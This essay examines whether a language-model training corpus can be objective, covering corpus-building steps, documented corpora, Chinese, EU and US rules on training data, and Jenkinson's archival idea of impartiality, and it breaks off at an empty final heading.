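# Whether a Training Corpus Can Be Objective

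## How a training corpus is made and what "objective" could mean

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large corpus can hold trillions of words, most of them from the open web. No team could read that much, so the people who build a corpus use software to download pages in bulk, extract the text and discard most of it. They also decide how often the remaining text will appear in training.

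Some laws now require training text to be objective and diverse. It is hard to say what would satisfy such a law without first looking at where people make choices in building a corpus and what "objective" can mean for a collection of text.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model receives stretches of text and has to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. After each prediction the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, wrote the probability of a whole document as a product:

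p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the document, s₁ to sₙ are its tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. Pretraining increases this product for the documents in the corpus. The formula has no term for truth or fairness. Training on a document makes similar text more probable, and a document that appears twice in the corpus has this effect twice.

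After pretraining, a model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. In post-training, developers shape its answers by showing it example dialogues, then pairs of answers with the better one marked, and often by setting it tasks that a program can check. Pretraining uses far more text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their pretraining used about 5.9 trillion tokens and over 90 percent of the computing. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering. It already included some instruction data, so the stages are not sharply separated. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these models had 4.05 terabytes of pretraining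 text, 3 gigabytes of example dialogues and less than 1 gigabyte of preference pairs. From here on, "training corpus" means the pretraining text unless stated otherwise.

### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a volunteer at a local history society publishes a web page about a rent strike in the 1970s. The page has a menu and a footer, several paragraphs in English, a few sentences in Spanish from one of the tenants, a list of the strikers' names, and a slur the landlord used, quoted in full.

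First, a crawler must find the page. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of what it reaches. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *CCNet* (2019), which describes an early pipeline for cleaning this archive, explains that each monthly snapshot comes from randomly exploring and sampling web addresses. So the archive is a sample, and staff at Common Crawl decide how to draw it. Corpus builders then choose which snapshots to use. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, used 25 of the 97 available snapshots to save storage and computing. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 and stopped at the end of 2024. If the volunteer's page was online only in a month that the builders skipped, it won't be in their corpus.

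The next step is text extraction. Common Crawl supplies each page both as raw web code and as ready-made plain text. *FLUX* (2026), a recent pipeline, follows the common practice of extracting its own text from the raw code. The choice of tool affects how much text is kept. In a sample of 900,000 pages, *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports an average of 6,580 characters per page in the ready-made text and 3,227 in text extracted with a tool called Resiliparse. Most of the difference is menus and copyright notices, which are no loss. But Resiliparse also keeps about 10 percent more text than a stricter tool, Trafilatura, including some section titles and dates, which can be useful content on a history page. Builders tend to choose a tool for its speed and yield. *FLUX* picked a third tool, Apex, because it produced nearly as many tokens as Resiliparse in about two thirds of the time.

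A language detector then estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the builders set the minimum for keeping it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists thresholds of 0.99 for C4, an English corpus from a single 2019 snapshot, 0.65 for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, and 0.5 for Dolma. A page with some Spanish in it could pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.99. So could a page in a minority dialect such as African-American English, which detectors recognise less well. Even at 0.5, this step removed 61.7 percent of Dolma's web data, measured in bytes, mostly because the builders had already decided to make an English corpus.

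Duplicates go next, because repeated text wastes training. Over twelve years of snapshots there is a great deal of it: exact copies made up more than three quarters of the 184.9 billion documents that the makers of *CuraWeb* (2026) started from. Near-copies require a judgment about how alike is too alike. A usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

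J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

When removing duplicates among academic papers, Ettinger and colleagues targeted pairs that were at least 75 percent similar. Among near-identical web pages, they kept the most recently crawled one, so if a newspaper had reprinted the volunteer's text, the crawl date would determine which version stayed. They note that heavily copied documents tend to be slightly better, but they knowingly discarded that signal so that they could later reintroduce repetition in a way they controlled.

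Filters may run before or after this step, and most corpora use several. The crudest are rules about form. The Gopher rules, named after a DeepMind language model, drop repetitive pages and documents under 50 or over 100,000 words. C4's filters removed every line without closing punctuation, which would delete the list of strikers. A quality classifier instead scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text chosen by its makers. CCNet's version of this idea measures resemblance to Wikipedia. For Olmo 3, the good examples were explanations from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" and three collections made up largely of chatbot instructions and conversations. A high score from that classifier means that a page reads somewhat like a helpful answer, which is a defensible criterion for training a chatbot but an odd way to judge local history.

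Two measures of text quality can each give the same result on every run and still disagree with each other. Soldaini and colleagues applied rules about form to Common Crawl and checked whether the shares of text with high, medium and low similarity to Wikipedia changed. To their surprise, the shares hardly changed, so the rules and the similarity score seem to measure different things.

Developers must then decide how much weight to give each part of the remaining text. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 buckets. To find the best share for each topic, they trained many small models on different mixes and tested them. They used the results to fit equations that predict how well any mix will do on each test, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. They measured performance in bits per byte, which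 is how improbable the correct answer is according to the model, divided by the answer's length. They limited the search to mixes that repeated no source more than about four to seven times.

The winning mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the crawl. It raised the average score, though scores fell on 13 of the 54 tests. The procedure produced different mixes when the team used test suites that emphasized question-answering, mathematics or code. The choice of tests therefore affected how much politics or history the model saw, though nobody set those amounts directly. Within each topic, the team then repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. In one example of this method, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent are included seven times.

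Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion, or roughly one in eighty of the original documents, contributed to the final mix.

### Four documented corpora and a current one

Builders have made these choices differently. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares four well-known corpora. Developers of leading models have since moved on to larger collections, but later builders borrowed freely from all four. The table follows the paper's comparison, with corrections from the corpora's own papers, and adds Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

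| Corpus | Source | Quality rule | Toxicity rule | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI, 2019) | Web pages linked from Reddit | A score of at least 3 "karma" for the link | Blocklist for sexually explicit and otherwise offensive content | List of the most frequent sites; text never released |
| The Pile (EleutherAI, 2021) | 22 collections, including web pages, papers, books, code and court opinions | Classifier for Common Crawl pages; elsewhere mainly the choice of collection | Mostly none; profanity counts for each collection | Datasheet, data statement and code |
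| ROOTS (BigScience, 2023) | Text in 59 languages, programming languages included | Rules against repetition, search-engine spam and page code | Removal of documents with a high ratio of flagged words, by language | Detailed paper and a public search tool |
| Dolma (Allen Institute, 2024) | Common Crawl, code, Reddit, papers, books, Wikipedia | Rules about form, from Gopher and C4 | Classifiers for "hate" and "NSFW" text | Text, software and reasons for many decisions |
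| Dolma 3 (Allen Institute, 2025) | Common Crawl, academic PDFs, code, mathematics, Wikipedia | Rules about form, a quality classifier and extra copies of high-scoring pages | For web pages, a blocklist of adult sites | Final mix, the larger pool behind it, and code |

Radford and colleagues wanted to build WebText from pages that people had already filtered, because they found much of Common Crawl unintelligible. Hiring people to filter the web would have cost too much, so they collected links that had received at least 3 karma on Reddit, which yielded about 8 million documents. They took that score as a hint that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", though those users did not know that their votes would help select training text for a model.

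Reddit users' votes also influenced later corpora. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) included an enlarged copy of WebText, counted it twice, and used it as the model of good writing for the classifier that filtered its Common Crawl pages. (Desai and colleagues attribute that filtering to jusText, which only extracts text.) Dolma 3's good examples include explanations from Reddit, so the same community's taste has influenced corpora made six years apart.

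The Pile also weights its sources by hand, counting English Wikipedia three times and the Common Crawl pages once. It prefers to "*document* rather than *eliminate*" offensive text, arguing that what is unsuitable depends on the use, though it leaves out a few whole collections. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus made by a workshop of more than a thousand researchers. Native speakers set its thresholds separately for each language. This is about as careful a method as anyone has tried, but the paper omits the thresholds, as Albalak and colleagues point out.

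To build Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues followed earlier recipes where these were known. When no recipe gave a clear answer, they trained test models of 1.2 billion parameters with and without a given filter and preferred whatever raised performance. In a footnote, they object to the phrase "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

The toxicity rules would treat the slur on the rent-strike page very differently. C4's makers dropped any document containing a single word from their list of bad words, so the whole page could be removed. Dolma's classifiers work on sentences and might remove only the quotation, leaving an account of a quarrel without the words that started it. ROOTS would probably keep the page, since one flagged word in several paragraphs is a low ratio. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist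 of 4.6 million sites and a score for suspicious words in the address. Neither checks the content, so a history society's page would pass whatever it quotes. The dataset's makers chose this approach because classifiers tend to remove too much writing from minorities, and word lists tend to remove too much legal and medical text.

### Four senses of objectivity

Like the builders of a training corpus, archivists and librarians have long had to choose, from more material than anyone can keep, what later users will be able to draw on. Desai and colleagues therefore treat corpora as informal archives and argue that values enter into every such choice. The comparison is imperfect because a machine reads the corpus, while people see only the model's output, and because a corpus rarely has a catalogue recording where each item came from. Corpus builders also choose text to improve a model's performance,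 whereas an archive keeps records as evidence and a library serves readers.

Both professions have also argued at length about whether a collection can be objective. They use "objective" in four senses, and the people who handle the rent-strike page would have to do different things to meet each one.

The first meaning of "objective" is *non-interference*, meaning that nobody's preferences influenced which pages the corpus keeps. A corpus drawn by lottery from all web addresses would qualify. A raw Common Crawl snapshot comes closer to this than any of the finished corpora, though people still designed the sampling.

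The *impersonal standards* sense of "objective" allows selectors to choose, provided they use criteria that any competent selector could apply. A minimum of 50 words easily qualifies, and so does a minimum of 3 karma, even though karma records only the preferences of Reddit's users. "Well written" qualifies only if trained readers would mostly agree about which pages fit that description.

*Balance* requires the corpus as a whole to represent views or groups in proportions that match some reference, such as equal space for tenants and landlords, or each group's share of the population. Whether the page belongs then depends on what else is in the corpus, and no one can check the balance until someone specifies the reference.

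Under the last meaning, *accountable procedure*, selectors may have preferences, but they must state what they chose, give reasons, keep a record and leave the decision open to challenge. The volunteer could then find out which rule removed the page, read why the rule exists and object to it.

A corpus can do well on one of these and badly on another. The builders of Dolma 3 published their rules, many of their reasons, their code and the text itself, so their procedure is largely accountable. But the corpus is not balanced if balance means having as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Because the text was released, Ceron and colleagues could run an automatic classifier over a random sample of 473,837 documents, excluding code and mathematics. It labelled 3.84 percent as left-leaning and 2.17 percent as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1, and the rest as neutral.

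## What the laws ask of training data

None of the main laws on AI data sets a ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents that Dolma 3 could have been built to match. China requires companies to make their training data more objective. The European Union requires representative data with few errors, but only for a limited class of systems. The US government wants neutral answers from the models it buys and places few requirements on the corpus.

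### China's Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at generative AI. They bind providers, meaning anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China.

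Article 7 covers data used in both pretraining and later training. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Under Article 7(4), they must also take effective measures to improve data quality and to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data".

The Measures define none of these four words. Objectivity is listed separately from truth and accuracy, so on an ordinary reading it should add something to them. A corpus containing only landlords' accounts of rent strikes, for example, could be entirely accurate. Checking the facts in each document would not reveal the fault, which would lie in the selection. Diversity might cover part of that gap, but it is also listed separately. The wording would allow objectivity to mean non-interference, impersonal standards,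 balance or accountable procedure. Article 7(4) also requires providers to "increase" objectivity without setting a level that would be enough.

Article 4 applies to the service as a whole. Providers and users must uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same paragraph prohibits content that incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Article 4 mentions the selection of training data only in its next paragraph, which requires measures against discrimination by race, faith, sex, age and several other traits. A provider therefore has to make its data more objective while running a service that upholds the Core Socialist Values.

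The scope is narrower than regulators first proposed. An April 2023 draft also covered services not offered to the public, and it required providers to retrain a model within three months of discovering unlawful output. Zou and Zhang describe how companies, academics and others objected during the consultation. The final text exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory that trains a model purely for research has no duty under Article 7(4).

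Regulators enforce the Measures mainly through registration. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In an inspection, a provider must explain the sources and types of its training data and the rules its annotators followed. The Measures contain no fines. Penalties come from other statutes, such as the Data Security Law. Where those set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, publish criticism, order a correction or, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also arrange technical measures against services offered from abroad, which in practice can mean blocking them.

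Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 services that completed filing in January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 more for March and April.

### The sampling tests behind the Measures

A regulator needs measurable criteria to check a corpus of several trillion words. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned the Measures into tests. The document is usually called TC260-003. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft only the national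 standard. Both documents set the same thresholds for training data.

Before collecting data, the provider takes a random sample from each source, meaning each domain name, data supplier or open dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection the provider samples again, and may use the data for training only if it meets the same 5 percent limit. All the remaining data must then pass through filters, which may be keyword lists, classifiers or human spot checks.

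The finished corpus must pass two further tests. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent of these must be free of the listed risks, which allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. Software must also check at least a tenth of all the data, with a pass rate of at least 98 percent. At a pass rate of 96 percent, a random sample of 4,000 gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, however big the corpus is. The standard sets a lower pass rate, 90 percent, for the model's own answers.

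An appendix lists the 31 risks in five groups. Eight are classed as content that violates core socialist values and closely follow Article 4 of the Measures. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two risks apply to specialised services such as medical information, and one of these risks is content grossly at odds with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception".

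The list of risks does not include one-sidedness. An item passes if it contains none of the listed risks, so the sampling tests can measure how much forbidden material remains in a corpus but not how fairly the permitted material represents its subjects. The tests therefore express compliance with the duty to uphold core socialist values as a percentage, but they have no equivalent measure for the duty to be objective.

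The tests can also exclude records of things that people now condemn. The discrimination heading is "contains discriminatory content", with no exception for quotation. An assessor could count the landlord's slur on the rent-strike page as a failure, even though the volunteer quoted it to document how the landlord treated his tenants. If more than one page in twenty on the history society's site contained such a quotation, a strict assessor would exclude the whole site, including pages on unrelated subjects such as church roofs.

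The standard has a separate diversity test, which is easy to pass. The provider must have more than one source for each language and each type of data. If it uses foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine this "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no figure for a reasonable mix. Assessors check the provider's records for compliance, and they accept a corpus with no foreign data.

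Objectivity appears once in the standard's requirements for training data, in the rules on annotation, which means adding labels or other information to examples. The clause concerns examples that teach a model to perform particular tasks, which are used mostly in post-training. A provider's written rules must be good enough to guide annotators towards data with "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". An assessor checks this by reading the rules for specific passages on those four qualities. The assessor doesn't test whether the resulting data are objective, and the clause doesn't cover the web pages that make up most of a pretraining corpus.

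A companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652, may contain a fuller test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when the translation came out. According to CSET's summary, safety in the draft includes removing content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

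The legal force of these standards is somewhat unclear. Zou and Zhang call TC260-003 mandatory, and its text describes requirements that providers must follow and an assessment report they must submit when they file. The "T" in GB/T, however, marks a recommended standard. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise concluded that the May 2024 draft of the national standard was not legally binding but might become so in practice, because companies need to show compliance to get a service approved.

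Developers run the tests themselves or hire an agency of their choice, though almost none hired one at the time of Bit Wise's analysis. The authorities then conduct their own tests of the model before release. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says that provincial regulators often expect better scores than the standard requires. It advises clients to show that their model refuses at least 97 percent of the questions it should refuse, rather than the required 95 percent.

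Checks on the corpus seem weaker than checks on the model. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data to its origin are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a company could train on non-compliant data and hide it. Regulators can prompt a finished model as often as they like, but they depend heavily on the company's samples and paperwork to check the corpus. Alibaba asked for lighter control of training data and more restrictions on output.

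Public enforcement in 2026 concentrated on matters other than the quality of training data. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. A nationwide campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps by early September, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and violations of minors' rights.

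### China's rules for companion services

Newer draft rules in China apply the test of values directly to the data. The Cyberspace Administration published them in December 2025 to cover "human-like" interactive services, such as AI companions and virtual partners. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that the draft required providers to choose datasets that aligned with core socialist values and reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The draft also required them to increase the diversity of their training data.

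The government issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 11 requires training data to come from lawful sources and comply with the law and with socialist core values. The final measures drop the phrase about traditional culture but still require providers to increase diversity. The same item requires them to make the model's output safer through methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of bad answers to teach a model what to avoid. The diversity requirement therefore looks like a safety measure at least as much as a demand for a range of views.

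Article 11 does not mention objectivity, truth or accuracy. The older duty still applies to companion services because, as Latham & Watkins notes, the new measures supplement the 2023 ones. A company that trains a model for a companion app must therefore use data that conform to core socialist values and take effective measures to make those data more objective.

The measures cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and education. Their enforcement rules are more specific than those in the 2023 Measures. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment must describe how the company processed its training data. Provincial regulators review these reports every year and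 can inspect a company that has failed to make an assessment. Where no other statute sets a penalty, serious violations can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to stop the service would matter far more to a large technology company than these fines.

### Representative data in the EU

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Each of these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose, and the Act does not require the data to be objective. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the company intends the system to be used on, and must take account of the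 place and setting where the system will operate.

This specifies what the data must represent, which the Chinese texts do not. If a company sells a program for ranking job applicants in Portugal, its data should resemble the people who apply for jobs in Portugal. They need not also resemble the population of the world or the range of opinion in Portuguese politics. The qualification about errors means that a provider must make its data as good as it reasonably can, but not perfect.

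Article 10 also regulates procedure. Providers must have suitable practices for making design choices, collecting data, establishing their origin, and labelling and cleaning them. They must state the assumptions behind the data, look for gaps, and examine the data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures against the biases they find. Much of this is close to accountable procedure, though providers answer to regulators and the public may never see the records.

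Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Training on web data does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including disclosure, but Article 10 does not apply to the models themselves. If a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model, it is unclear how far the company's duty extends to that model's pretraining corpus.

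For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own compliance and keep technical documentation that covers the training data. Market surveillance authorities can demand access to the datasets. A breach can bring a fine, which for a large company can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Mills reports that in July 2026 an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

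### Neutral outputs in US government contracts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies their instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). A developer that doesn't supply the government, directly or through a reseller, has no duties under the order or the memorandum.

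The order's principles are "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

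The order uses the word "objectivity", as Chinese law does, but the order uses it to describe answers. It describes training data only where it defines a language model as one trained on "vast, diverse datasets". Vendors do not have to prove that their datasets are diverse.

The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. Suppose a quality classifier discards more conservative pages than liberal ones, and its makers neither intended this nor knew about it. They have not intentionally encoded a judgment, even if the model's answers lean left as a result. A company that secretly instructed its model to favour one party would break the rule, but it might not if it published the instruction where every user could easily read it.

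Before buying a model, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Of the three kinds of card, only a data card would focus on the corpus, and the Office of Management and Budget says vendors seldom produce all three. A vendor can meet the minimum requirement with a model card that barely describes the training text.

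Agencies may ask for more, depending on how they plan to use the model. They can request an account of the pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, the kinds of output its safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. They can also ask which training took place outside the United States and about changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal one. A vendor that had filtered its corpus to pass the Chinese 96 percent test would presumably have to disclose this if an agency asked. But the memorandum discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

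Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to make their purchasing policies comply with the memorandum. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can. The memorandum will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

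One agency's contract terms go further than the principles they are based on. On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave its contracting officers a clause to insert where AI is a predominant part of a purchase. Under the clause, an AI system's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or point of view. That wording does not require intent. If a model leans to one side because its corpus did, the contractor is responsible and must correct the problem at its own cost. The clause therefore gives contractors a reason to care about the corpus, although it sets no standard for the corpus's political balance.

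Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. A prompt pair is two prompts that differ only in the side they concern, such as requests to defend each party's tax plan. If the model defends one plan warmly and the other grudgingly, it is treating the two sides differently. Contractors must repeat their checks every year and give the government a summary if it asks.

The clause also requires contractors to document the characteristics of the data "where reasonably knowable" and announce important changes to training sources "to the extent known and disclosable". These exceptions are generous, since a firm that resells another company's model may know very little about its data. The Department of Energy lists "curated data sources" among the processes that promote factual answers, so it accepts data selection as a way to comply.

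If a contractor breaks the clause, the department first sends a written notice and sets a deadline for fixing the breach. After that it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the breach in the contractor's performance evaluation or move to end the contract. The clause does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

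The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule and status | Who must comply | What must be objective | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, Article 7(4); in force since August 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Data: more truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Filing and security assessment for services that can influence opinion; inspections |
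| China, GB/T 45654-2025; recommended standard, in effect since November 2025 | The same providers, in practice when they file | Data: nearly free of 31 listed risks; objectivity only in annotation rules | Providers' own sampling and records; regulators' separate tests of the model |
| China, measures on human-like services; in force since July 2026 | Providers of AI companions and similar services | Data: in line with core socialist values, and diverse; no mention of objectivity | Safety assessments, yearly review, fines, suspension |
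| EU, AI Act, Article 10; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data: representative and as free of errors as possible, for the intended purpose | Mostly self-assessment; authorities' access to data; fines |
| US, Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025 with no end date, and memorandum M-26-04, which lapses in December 2027 unless extended | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their vendors | Output: truthful and neutral, with no hidden intentional slant | Vendors' documents, users' reports, termination of contracts |
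| US, Energy Department clause; in use since May 2026 | The department's contractors, where AI is a predominant part of the purchase | Output: default answers that favour no party or viewpoint | Prompt pairs, yearly checks, withheld payment |

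## The view that a collection is impartial if nobody chooses

The simplest way to keep a selector's preferences out of a training corpus is to have no selector. This is objectivity as non-interference, and its best-known defender was the archivist Hilary Jenkinson (1882–1961), who worked for 48 years at the Public Record Office, the British government's central archive. He set out the argument in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commissioned out of concern for the records of the First World War. In 2026 three researchers at Stanford found a technical reason to try something similar with the web, though they wanted better models rather than impartiality.

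### Records that nobody wrote for posterity

Eastwood (2004) recounts in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes* that Jenkinson trained on the medieval records of the Exchequer, the king's finance department. His definition of an archive suits such records well. It says that a document belongs to an archive if someone drew it up or used it in the course of business, and if the people responsible for that business, or their successors, kept it for their own reference. In a passage that Stapleton quotes in *Jenkinson and Schellenberg*, he insisted that "Archives are not collected" but grow, almost as a tree or an animal does.

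Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, reconstructs the steps from this definition to impartiality. Offices produce records because their routines require them. People carry out a routine transaction only to complete it, so they have no further aim in recording it. Archives were therefore not drawn up "in the interest or for the information of posterity", as Pilger quotes the *Manual* in *Archivists and Historians*, and nobody prepared them to answer the questions historians later bring.

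*Jewish History and Archives*, a 1953 lecture by Jenkinson, gives the example of an accountant who lists his spending to satisfy an auditor. Two centuries later, scholars argue over whether one item in the list helps to date a play by Shakespeare. The accountant may have been cheating the auditor, but he had no reason to mislead anyone about Shakespeare.

Impartial records can still be false, and the people who wrote them can be dishonest. Jenkinson claims only that any slant in them comes from the original business, not from the question a researcher asks later. The landlord's rent ledger from the 1970s rent strike would qualify. It would show which tenants stopped paying and when, because the landlord wanted the money. The volunteer's web page about the strike would not, since the volunteer wrote it to inform posterity.

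Jenkinson also thought that records depend on one another for their meaning. An office records its business across many papers, and a letter may be unintelligible without the reply and the memo that followed, so removing some papers changes what readers can learn from the rest.

An archivist who selects does harm on both counts, because he breaks up the file and brings into it what Jenkinson called "an element of his personal judgment" (quoted in Tschan, 2002, *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*). The surviving papers then partly reflect one person's opinion of what historians will want. Jenkinson thought historians would select no better, because they would favour their own research, and he doubted that anyone could predict what later scholars would need. His own career supports that doubt. When he joined the Record Office in 1906, historians were only just becoming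 interested in old accounts, even medieval ones. A selector working a generation earlier, with the best professional advice, might well have thrown the accountant's list away.

### Leaving destruction to the office

No archive could keep everything. When the *Manual* appeared, The Spectator's *War Archives* (1922) reported an estimate that the official papers of the war were as bulky as everything the Record Office had accumulated by July 1914. The War Office alone had many hundreds of tons of them in a London suburb. Jenkinson saw that leaving their survival to chance was hard to defend. But he also thought older archives were impartial partly because chance, or considerations that had nothing to do with historians, had determined what survived.

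Jenkinson's solution was to let the office that made the records destroy them. Throwing out papers that the office no longer needs is part of its ordinary business, so on Jenkinson's reasoning the remaining papers are as impartial as before. The administrator who does this must think only of the office's practical needs and never of history. Jenkinson proposed a "Golden Rule" as a test. If some accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor should be able to carry on the work with the least possible inconvenience. A central registry in each office would control copying and filing so that less paper piled up. The archivist could remove exact duplicates but little else.

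In practice he compromised a little. During the Second World War he wrote guidance on what offices could discard, and late in life he conceded that selection for the sake of research was inevitable, though he still did not want archivists to do it. The American archivist Theodore Schellenberg, who called him "an old fossil", thought that selecting records was the archivist's job.

The main objection is that Jenkinson's solution only moves the choice to someone else, often the person with the most to hide. Cook points out in *What is Past is Prologue* that Jenkinson's rule would entitle a president such as Richard Nixon to destroy any record that showed him in a bad light. At the extreme, it would allow what happened in the Soviet Union, where archival records were valued only to the extent that they matched the official view of history. As long as the landlord was thinking of his business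 and not of historians, he too could burn his ledger on the day the tenants sued, and the archivist would have no standing to object.

Cook also mentions that someone tampered with the British archives of the First World War to make Field Marshal Sir Douglas Haig look less to blame for the slaughter on the Western Front. Whoever did it was thinking about posterity, so Jenkinson's premise failed for some of the very records that had prompted his book. Keeping those records in official hands had not protected them.

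Hohmann offers a partial defence. Jenkinson never promised that an office would leave behind a good or well-organised record. The surviving records result from the office's own decisions, including its decisions about what to destroy, so they are evidence about the office. If the landlord's files are complete except for the ledger, the gap is informative. I find this partly persuasive, but it depends on someone being able to see that a ledger once existed. It also supports a narrower conclusion than people usually want, because the files would show faithfully how the landlord ran and concealed his affairs without giving a fair account of the strike.

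### Training on the unfiltered web

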